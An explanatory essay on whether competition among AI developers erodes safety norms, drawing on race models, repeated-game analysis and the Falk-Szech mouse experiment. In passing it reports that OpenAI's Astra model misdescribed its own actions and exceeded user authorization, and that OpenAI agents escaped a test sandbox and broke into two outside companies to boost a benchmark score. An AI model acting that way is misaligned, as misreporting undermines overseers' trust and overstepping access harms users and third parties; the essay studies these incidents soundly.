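# Does competition between AI developers erode safety norms? What the evidence on markets and morals shows

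## What is being asked, and how competition could lower standards

Companies that build large AI models share expectations about careful conduct, called *safety norms*. For example, a developer should test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and should hold the model back if the tests go badly. The same companies compete for customers, staff and technical leadership, and caution takes time. Economists have long asked how markets affect morals, and whether competition weakens safety norms is a recent form of that question.

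A case from 2026 shows how developers may have to choose between fixing a model and releasing it sooner. On September 28, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. It had regressed on two internal tests, as 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. Astra did not always describe accurately what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorized. On the same day, OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same as its predecessor and, by Anthropic's account, was more than 30 percent faster. Anthropic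 gave the new model cybersecurity protections that it had previously kept for stronger ones, so it was not obviously careless. But while OpenAI repaired Astra, its customers could try a competitor's new product.

### What the norms ask for, and who benefits

Developers have written down many of these expectations. A developer's published promise to follow a norm is a *safety commitment*, usually found in a longer document called a safety framework or policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon) at which the developer must add protections. Nine specify when testing happens, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Nine state conditions for stopping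 a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development. These counts date from December 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists several later versions of Anthropic's policy.

Publishing test results is part of the practice too. METR cites trials in which Anthropic measured how much one of its models helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. Some of this now has legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though it lets them set their own thresholds. Other parts rest only on promises. The day after OpenAI's delay, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary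 commitments.

The people who gain most from this care are often not the developer's customers. Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on people outside it an *externality*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company was involved in the test. The economic damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he feared a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he also wrote that similar,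 less severe incidents had happened at his own company.

A developer that releases carelessly therefore keeps the revenue and passes on much of the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the incentive to invest in safety is weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The Astra case is easier for a market to handle because an agent that oversteps its instructions annoys the paying user first, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix it. But a developer may not lose any customers if its model helps a stranger plan an attack.

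### The channels

Competition could lower conduct in at least five ways.

- *Cost pressure.* A rival that tests less can charge less or reach customers sooner. The careful firm then earns less, and has less to spend on care.
- *Replacement reasoning.* This is the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a national version of it, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."
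- *Market selection.* The least scrupulous participants may win the business and so set the outcome, even if nobody's view of right and wrong has changed.
- *Customers who want leniency.* Some buyers gain when a supplier lowers its standards. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.
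- *Learning from others' lapses.* A firm that sees a rival skip a precaution may decide that skipping is normal, or that its own restraint is wasted. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices partly on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

Competition could also raise standards, for example through reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He is describing his own company's strategy and gives no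 figures.

Customers may want developers to be careful because they benefit from it themselves. Axios noted that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the dispute with the Defense Department. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the industry mathematically. In the model, firms that build products on top of a language model compete partly on safety, and generally invest more in it than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little, because others capture part of the benefit. The result for suppliers is more relevant here, since the safety norms described above mostly concern them.

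Investors might also reward caution. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7 percent at the market's opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish delay. The last way competition could raise standards is by making societies richer, since richer people can afford to insist on better conduct.

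### An old debate, and Shleifer's version of it

Long before there was an AI industry, economists and philosophers argued about whether markets improve or erode morals. Montesquieu wrote in the eighteenth century that *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, builds trust between strangers, and Adam Smith expected markets to civilize the people who trade in them. Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen instead thought that market activity alienates people and breeds dishonesty. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, trace both views to the present and call the experimental evidence so far inconclusive.

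In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer describes how competition can erode ethical conduct without anyone being greedy. He considers five practices that many people condemn: child labor, corruption, very high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings, and commercial ventures by universities. Suppose a factory owner dislikes employing children, but competitors employ them. Children cost less than adults relative to what they produce, so the competitors cut their prices and the owner's income falls. Shleifer treats ethical conduct as a normal good, which people buy less of as their income falls, so the owner becomes less willing to give up income to avoid employing children. If profits were already close to zero, the owner must hire children or close.

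The same reasoning implies that bribes should spread fastest where they save the briber money, such as by reducing a tax bill, because the firm can pass the saving on to its customers. A bribe paid on top of the official price of a permit raises costs and gives the payer a reason to complain. Shleifer grants that this second kind of corruption is also common, and he explains it by competition for government jobs. Where senior officials auction posts, honest candidates cannot afford them, so competition selects for corrupt officials even without a product market.

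He expects moral appeals to have little effect on firms with no profits to spare. Protests can influence Nike, which earns extra from its brand, but not a subcontractor close to bankruptcy. He also doubts that the market will correct itself, since honest firms may fail before their rivals are found out. Still, he concludes that competition, on balance, probably promotes ethical behavior in the long run because it drives growth. Richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, through both private choices and law enforcement, and their ideas of what is ethical become less tribal.

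The paper illustrates its argument with examples but doesn't measure anything. In each example the condemned conduct is profitable, so the examples cannot show how often competition punishes misconduct instead. The paper's argument about costs applies to AI developers more readily than its optimism about economic growth. The cost argument suggests that a developer with a comfortable lead or healthy margins can absorb a delay that a struggling one cannot. The optimism is harder to apply because gains from growth arrive over decades, while OpenAI had to decide about a model it planned to release the following month.

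### Norm erosion and norm compliance

Shleifer's factory owner may employ children while still believing that child labor is wrong. This is a failure of *norm compliance*, the extent to which people do what they consider acceptable. *Norm erosion* is a change in what people consider acceptable, as when the owner, after some years, no longer sees anything wrong with child labor. Huber and colleagues note that economists have worried about both: competitive pressure can create incentives for unethical practices, and it can undermine moral values. Theorists often study only the first. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) assume that market interactions do not change people's underlying preferences and ask how competition affects the trade-off between profit and ethics.

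We can't tell from conduct alone which of the two has happened. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore measured a norm separately from behavior. Participants in their experiment could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, a charity lost a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. The researchers asked 62 other people how most participants in their session would rate taking the 20 francs, and paid 10 francs to those who gave the most common answer. Sixty-one of the 62 said that most would rate it socially inappropriate. So participants who took the money were very probably breaking a norm they knew. The measurement does not show whether trading changes the norm, because these 62 people took no part in the main experiment's markets.

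The remedy depends on whether competition has changed only what developers do or also what they believe. If they still believe in careful testing and skip it only because rivals do, a rule that binds all of them, or an audit that exposes cheats, can restore it fairly quickly. If they no longer believe in it, easing the competitive pressure will not bring it back. Staff would see no reason to spend the extra time on testing, and would have less interest in supporting a rule or reporting a breach. Someone would have to persuade them of the norm again, or impose it on them even though they think it is pointless.

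Statements from inside the industry in 2026 look more like a compliance problem than an erosion of norms. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development, acknowledging that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". People whose standards had eroded would be unlikely to ask for this. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company's norms can also weaken without anyone changing their mind, if the staff with the strictest standards leave. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race.

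Some standards can be relaxed without loss. Shleifer mentions the old moral rule against lending at interest, which may once have served a purpose but no longer does. Similarly, a developer that drops an uninformative test lowers a standard without making anyone less safe.

### What kind of evidence could answer the question

Laboratory experiments are the best way to identify causes. Researchers assign people at random to a competitive or a non-competitive setting, so if average conduct differs by more than chance would produce, the setting must be the cause. But these experiments are artificial. Participants are mostly students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and the harm may be a lost donation or, in the best-known study, the death of a mouse. Results also depend heavily on how researchers turn "competition" and "morality" into a task. Huber and colleagues had 45 teams each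 design an experiment on the same question, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

Studies of real industries cover firms with money and reputations at stake, but they isolate the effect of competition less well than experiments do, because towns with many competing firms also differ from towns with few in other ways. Firms also hide misconduct. The harms in industries that researchers can observe well tend to be much smaller and more familiar than those that AI developers worry about.

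The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence on this question, but also the hardest to interpret. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, and more than two years later METR found only twelve companies that had one. Several influences also act on the same few firms at once. OpenAI held Astra back one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and about a week after it paused training of its most advanced models following a series of incidents with its agents. Any of these could have contributed to the delay, so it is weak evidence that a safety norm alone withstood competition.

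## When cutting safety pays: a single race and repeated dealing

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down to be more careful, but if it slows down too much, one of them overtakes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how careful a leader can be without losing its lead, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Economists who model AI races were still citing the paper in 2026.

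### A single race

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

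Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must cut its own safety to just under s − D. Its system would then work safely with a probability of about s − D, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's system works, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. The follower is indifferent when

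s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses s = D/e, because more caution would let the follower overtake it and less would add risk without any benefit. When D/e is more than 1, the leader chooses total safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, meaning the teams mind losing more, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 percent, even though the lead is the same and neither team is less competent. If the teams are level, the formula gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero.

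Armstrong and colleagues describe a model in which no team wants a disaster, but each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further.

### More teams and more information

The expected lead depends on how much the teams differ. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is high, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, and the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own) is for every team to take no precautions.

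Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, the added risk outweighs that gain here. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions sharply, and leads are often small. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the other two states. Which of those two is safer depends on the parameter values. With two teams,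 e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the top row, because organizations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now sell their models, and anyone can compare them. This situation is closer to the bottom row, although companies also have stronger models they have not released.

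Adding teams raises the risk both when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and when they know every team's capability. In the second case, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two teams shrinks as the field grows. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if µ is high, because only weak teams cut corners and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

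In most later models, more competitors also mean more danger, though for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the model keep racing even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off on average.

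### Meeting the same rival again

The teams above race only once, so none of them can respond to what another did in an earlier race. AI developers release models repeatedly and can watch one another between releases. If one firm skips a safety test, its rivals may skip theirs in the next round.

The usual starting point for this situation is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a label that Axios applied to AI developers in July 2026. In each round, two firms choose to be careful or careless. Each earns R if both are careful and P if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns T and the careful firm earns S, where T > R > P > S. A firm therefore earns more in that round by being careless, whatever the other does. If the firms meet only once, both are careless and earn P, even though both would prefer R.

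Now suppose they keep meeting. Each firm is careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, and careless from then on, a strategy that game theorists call a *grim trigger*. Discovery takes L rounds. A cheat earns T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards. Let d be the weight that a firm gives to the next round compared with this one, which is its patience multiplied by the chance that the contest continues. Staying careful is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good when

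d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction is what a firm gains in each round by cheating undetected, divided by what it loses in each round once its rival finds out.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 0.5. The minimum d is therefore 0.50 if firms discover cheating after one round, 0.71 if they take two rounds, and 0.84 if they take four.

We can apply this to a race that could end at any time, with a patience of 0.95 and a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The 20 percent comes from a game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which two companies race for at least five rounds and then face that chance after every round. In that game, an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1, but unsafe moves add to the company's own risk of losing everything at the end.

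These values give d = 0.76. A firm that stays careful can expect a total of 12.5. Cheating yields 11.2 if the rival notices after two rounds, 13.5 after three and 15.3 after four. The firm therefore does better by staying careful only if the rival would notice cheating within two rounds. If each round is a model release, rivals have to uncover a skipped test within two releases to deter cheating.

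The chance that the race ends matters as much as the lag. At 5 percent per round, cheating doesn't pay if the rival notices within six rounds. At 50 percent, d falls to 0.475, and cheating pays even if the rival notices after a single round. Developers who believe a decisive breakthrough is close have less reason to protect a cooperative relationship, since they don't expect it to last.

Repeated dealing makes care possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to be careless in every round, carelessness is stable too. Facing the same choice many times restrains a firm only if it has a partner who can respond to its earlier choices.

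Some evidence suggests that people do respond in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reproduces its players' behavior with a small set of strategies that depend on what the opponent does. But the formula above treats every round as a fresh start, so it leaves out who is ahead. A developer that cheats may keep its lead after its rivals find out.

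### Capability and conduct

Requiring AI developers to be more transparent could make a disaster more or less likely, depending on what they have to reveal. In the single race, teams can make a disaster more likely by learning how capable their rivals are, and competitors can see from a benchmark score how close the race is. In repeated dealing, firms find restraint easier to sustain when they can see how carefully their rivals behave. An audit of a company's tests lets its rivals check whether it kept its promises.

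The two kinds of information overlap, though, when the norm is about speed, because a sudden jump in a rival's capability shows that the rival did not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

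Firms cannot sustain a safe pace when the risk is low, but they can when it is high, however slowly they learn about each other. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (staying level with safety research) are both stable, and a firm keeps to the safe pace because it expects its rival to start racing if it cheats. This deters cheating only if rivals see new capabilities soon enough. For example, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, which its rival cannot undo by racing in response. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the lag.

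Their model doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues. In the single race, a team that sees a close rival can only cut its precautions, whereas firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also use what they learn about a rival to reward its restraint with their own.

Fast detection can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each decide when to stop developing for good and learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. In its worked example, racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. Shorter delays generally help when each firm trusts the other to be rational. But if a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, fast detection tempts it to keep developing until it learns that the rival has stopped. When trust is low, with each firm seeing about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational,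 an agreement to stop together works if the average delay is long but fails once it drops below about 2.3 units. Firms become willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects the effect of monitoring to depend on the stage of the race. Early on, a leader that can confirm its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end, a follower that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Tan argues for this in words rather than deriving it from the model's equations, but it is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result that close, visible races are dangerous.

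### When a disaster would ruin everyone

Tan's model shows how developers can fail to hold back even if a disaster would destroy them too. In the model, two developers race to deploy a system, and both lose the same amount in a disaster, whoever caused it.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, each developer would lose 100 in a disaster, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Considered on its own, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 37.5, because 80 percent of the prize has to cover the cost of 10 and an expected loss of 20. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't faces the expected loss of 20 either way, so it will deploy once the prize reaches 12.5. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 200, the first threshold rises to 62.5 while the second stays at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds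 the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

The expected loss cancels out here because of the assumptions that the disaster is shared and that the system is equally safe whoever deploys it. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the disaster is also shared, but the follower can win only by being less careful than the leader. With the earlier numbers, overtaking would reduce the chance of a safe outcome from 50 to 20 percent. The follower stays behind because it would bear part of that extra danger itself.

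Tan also assumes that the rival will go ahead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the case where both sides can refrain from building superintelligence. A side that builds it alone wins the prize if the system is safe and suffers a disaster if it is not. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gamble is worse than a joint pause whenever the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If the disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

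Above that point, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful. In the repeated-game terms, T has fallen below R, so neither side gains by cheating a careful partner and the detection lag no longer matters. But each side still prefers to build if it expects the other to build, so both need assurance that the other will be careful more than they need a threat of punishment. The argument works only for people who accept these estimates. A developer that puts the risk at 1 percent and the loss from disaster at nine times the prize is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

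Even where cooperation is possible, a developer that slows down alone may end up worse off. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk is high enough to sustain joint restraint, but a leader that slows down for a while when its rival never does ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. Although the loss is small, a profit-maximizing firm will not slow down under these conditions.

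A penalty that falls only on the developer responsible does not cancel out. Tan finds that it must be twice the cost of the disaster to each developer before private decisions match what is best for both together. In the example above, a penalty of 200 raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. But a company could not put up the cost of a global disaster as collateral, and courts would not survive to collect a fine afterwards. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Deposits smaller than the full penalty would still help somewhat. Sharing the prize also works. If the loser were guaranteed 40 percent of it, the threshold would again be 62.5.

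When an accident falls short of global ruin, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies. In the race model, the leader's choice of safety level depends on who bears the harm. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 when a disaster ruined everyone. If a failed system instead ruins only its maker, the other team still gets its 0.4. The follower then overtakes only if s − 0.3 is more than 0.4, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.7 without being overtaken. If all the harm falls on outsiders, neither team loses anything in an accident, so the follower overtakes whenever it can. The leader then loses if it goes above 0.3, and it has no selfish reason to go even that high.

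### Does care always cost speed?

In most of these models, caution slows a developer down, which is realistic for some precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

Other precautions improve the product. Tsoy models firms that build on a shared language model and suffer when it misbehaves. A travel agency's chatbot, for instance, might give a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. Extra safety training makes such accidents rarer, and Tsoy assumes it never makes the language model less useful. The supplier of the language model gains too, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because its customers will pay more for access. However, Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

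*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about checking what AI systems produce. In a market full of cheap, unverified output, a company can stand out by selling results it has verified. But in lightly regulated markets, firms can often check less, leave others to deal with the early failures, and compete on speed until they face lawsuits or a damaged reputation, so buyers' rewards for care may come too late.

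Devoting more resources to safety is also different from slowing down, and in one model it reduces risk much less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The labs start by devoting 5 percent of their computing power to safety research, and racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab has to raise its safety share to 25 percent, the risk falls to 53.6 percent. If the labs instead share a limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for them as a group, it falls to 4.1 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed many of the other values.

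### Is there only one prize?

Gan's model also helps separate two reasons for racing. A lab gains commercially by finishing before its rivals, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Together, these reasons lead the three labs to finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common limit. Removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two outcomes. Because the two reasons reinforce each other, the contest's share of the gap depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

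The weight on the contest partly reflects Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. He made the contest strong enough to explain that share. When the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumption. The model can show what would have to drive such a race, but not that labs are racing this fast.

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all the labs would be level and would slow to the coordinated pace. This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found in their 2013 model, where level teams take no precautions at all. Teams in that model can still get ahead by being reckless, whereas under instant sharing any advance reaches rivals at once, so no lab can gain a lead. In practice, as Gan acknowledges, labs publish late and keep some findings private,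 so real openness may bring rivals closer together without removing the reward for getting in front.

Losing may also be less bad for a developer than race models tend to assume. Several AI companies earn money at the same time, and OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 Astra without leaving the market. This corresponds to low enmity in the 2013 model. If a developer that loses gives up only a fifth of the prize (e = 0.2), a lead of 0.2 is enough for total safety.

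The outcome may also be uncertain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, not firms, in which greater capability only improves a side's chance of winning. That chance depends on the side's lead relative to the uncertainty about the technology. If the lead equals the uncertainty, the stronger side wins 73 percent of the time when both hold back. As the uncertainty disappears, even the smallest lead makes victory certain. The paper argues that self-interest can lead countries to accept a moratorium.

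Developers may not expect today's market to last, however. Tan assumes that whoever first builds AI with general human-level abilities will dominate every field and leave almost nothing for whoever comes second. A developer that believes this has an enmity close to 1, so its rivals can be less cautious in a single race. It also expects the contest to end soon, which lowers d and weakens the restraint that comes from repeated dealing. The belief makes carelessness more attractive in both models, even if the belief is wrong.

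## The mouse experiment and the dispute over repetition

In the race models above, a developer's incentives change but its dislike of causing harm does not. Competing in a market might also change how much people mind doing harm. In 2012 two economists in Germany, Falk and Szech, tested this by offering people money to let a mouse die. *Morals and Markets* (2013) reported that people accepted the death far more often when they traded with one another than when they decided alone. Later work pointed to repetition as another explanation, because the traders faced the choice ten times and the people deciding alone faced it once.

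### Ten euros or a mouse

The experiment used real mice that laboratories had bred for research, no longer needed and would otherwise have killed, according to the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). When a participant saved a mouse, the researchers bought it and paid for its care. The experiment therefore rescued hundreds of mice, but participants learned this only afterwards, as Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2016) explain in *Homo moralis*. Before deciding, they watched a video of a mouse being gassed, and they knew that their own mouse would be killed only if they took the money.

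In the simplest version, 124 people each chose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse, and 57 of them (46.0 percent) took the money. Another 96 people decided whether they would accept each amount on a list from 2.50 to 50 euros. The lowest payment a person will accept to cause a harm is their *reservation price*, and researchers interpret a lower price as weaker morals. About the same share of people accepted 10 euros on the list as in the simple choice. Even at 50 euros, 27.1 percent refused, according to a passage from the original article on the personal web page *Markets Tempt*.

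In the two-person market, a seller held the mouse and bargained with a buyer over 20 euros. If they agreed on a price, the seller received it, the buyer kept the rest of the 20 euros, and the mouse died. If they did not agree, neither earned anything and the mouse lived. They traded in a *double auction*, in which both sides can post offers and accept the other side's at any moment. After ten rounds, the researchers drew one at random and carried out its result. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72.2 percent) agreed to 10 euros or less in at least one round.

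The larger market had seven buyers and nine sellers, so at least two sellers went without a deal in every round. Here 76 percent of the 54 sellers agreed to sell for 10 euros or less. Prices fell over the rounds, and a mouse's life sold for an average of 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Some traders never made a deal, 22.2 percent in the two-person market and 24.1 percent in the larger one.

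Falk and Szech ran the experiment again with shop coupons, which a seller simply lost by trading, to check whether people who bargain settle for less whatever they are selling. Sellers in a market gave up their coupons about as often as people deciding alone, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The setting seemed to make a large difference only when a trade did harm.

The two-person market has no competition in the ordinary sense, because the seller has one possible buyer and no rival. In the larger market, where sellers do have rivals, the share accepting 10 euros was about four percentage points higher than in the two-person market, a difference that Deckers and colleagues found could easily be chance. Most of the reported effect came from the difference between deciding alone and bargaining with one other person.

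### Which setting was the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the results support the opposite conclusion. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees two prices and decides whether to pay the extra, without bargaining. The person deciding alone in the experiment is in the same position, since saving the mouse costs a fixed 10 euros. Two people bargaining over a known sum are more like the parties to a wage negotiation. On this reading, people acted most morally in the setting that most resembles a market.

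Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, reply that economists have used the double auction in hundreds of experiments to study markets, and that it reliably produces the prices theory predicts for competitive markets. A shopper can also learn something about other people from a supermarket price, because it emerged from what they were willing to buy and sell, whereas nobody had traded at the 10 euros the researchers offered.

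This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. An AI developer deciding when to release a model isn't much like the shopper or the haggling pair. The experiment is more useful for studying which features of a situation make people accept harm, and the other objections are relevant to that question.

Breyer and Weimann prefer to compare how many mice died rather than how many sellers were willing to trade. By that measure, the two-person market did about as much harm as individual choice, with 47.7 percent of mice dying in the market and 45.9 percent when people decided alone. But in the market, either trader could save the mouse. Falk and Szech calculate that if traders had been as willing to accept 10 euros as people deciding alone, both would have accepted in only about 21 percent of pairs (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann object that a pair does not need to split the money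 equally, because someone content with 5 euros can leave 15 for the other. But almost all the pairs who made a deal settled on 10 euros each, so uneven splits cannot explain many of the deaths. People did accept 10 euros more readily in the market, but the death count does not show this because both traders had to agree.

In the larger market, a seller's refusal was less likely to save a mouse, because the buyer could turn to another seller. On average, 4.9 of the 7 possible trades went ahead, so the number of mice killed was 70 percent of the maximum. The number of willing sellers is a better guide to people's morals than the number of deaths, which matters more to anyone who bears the harm.

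### Too many changes at once

When people moved from the individual choice to the market, the price was no longer fixed, and a second person shared the responsibility. They also played ten rounds, each with only a one-in-ten chance of counting. Breyer and Weimann argue that nobody can tell which of these changes altered people's behavior.

Falk and Szech compare their method to finding out whether a car or a bicycle gets you somewhere faster. You can time the journeys even though the two vehicles differ in many ways. This is a fair defense if the aim is to compare whole institutions, but it does not help someone who wants to know which part of the market to change.

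They have a better answer to the objection about payment. The people with the price list also knew that only one of their twenty decisions would count, and they behaved much like those who made a single choice. This suggests that people do not care less about a decision just because it is unlikely to be carried out. But the list could not test the effect of repeating the same choice, because each line offered a different amount.

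Breyer and Weimann also point out that Falk and Szech never asked participants beforehand whether killing mice was wrong. Falk and Szech left the question out because they worried that people who had just stated a principle would try to act consistently with it. Deckers and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the choice had a moral side. Among their 310 participants, agreeable people took the money less often, and people who scored high on a questionnaire about manipulative attitudes took it more often. Owning a pet, having more spending money or studying a subject that involves animal experiments made no detectable difference.

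In *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Luetge and Rusch (2013) argue that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules around them, and that the experiment does not show which alternative to a market would do better. Falk and Szech's response partly supports the second point. They suggest that markets weaken moral restraint by showing people what others find acceptable, by letting traders share the guilt, and by encouraging replacement reasoning. They add that the last two can arise in any group, and that in another experiment with mice they found groups behaving less morally than individuals. If so, moving a decision from a market to a committee would not necessarily help.

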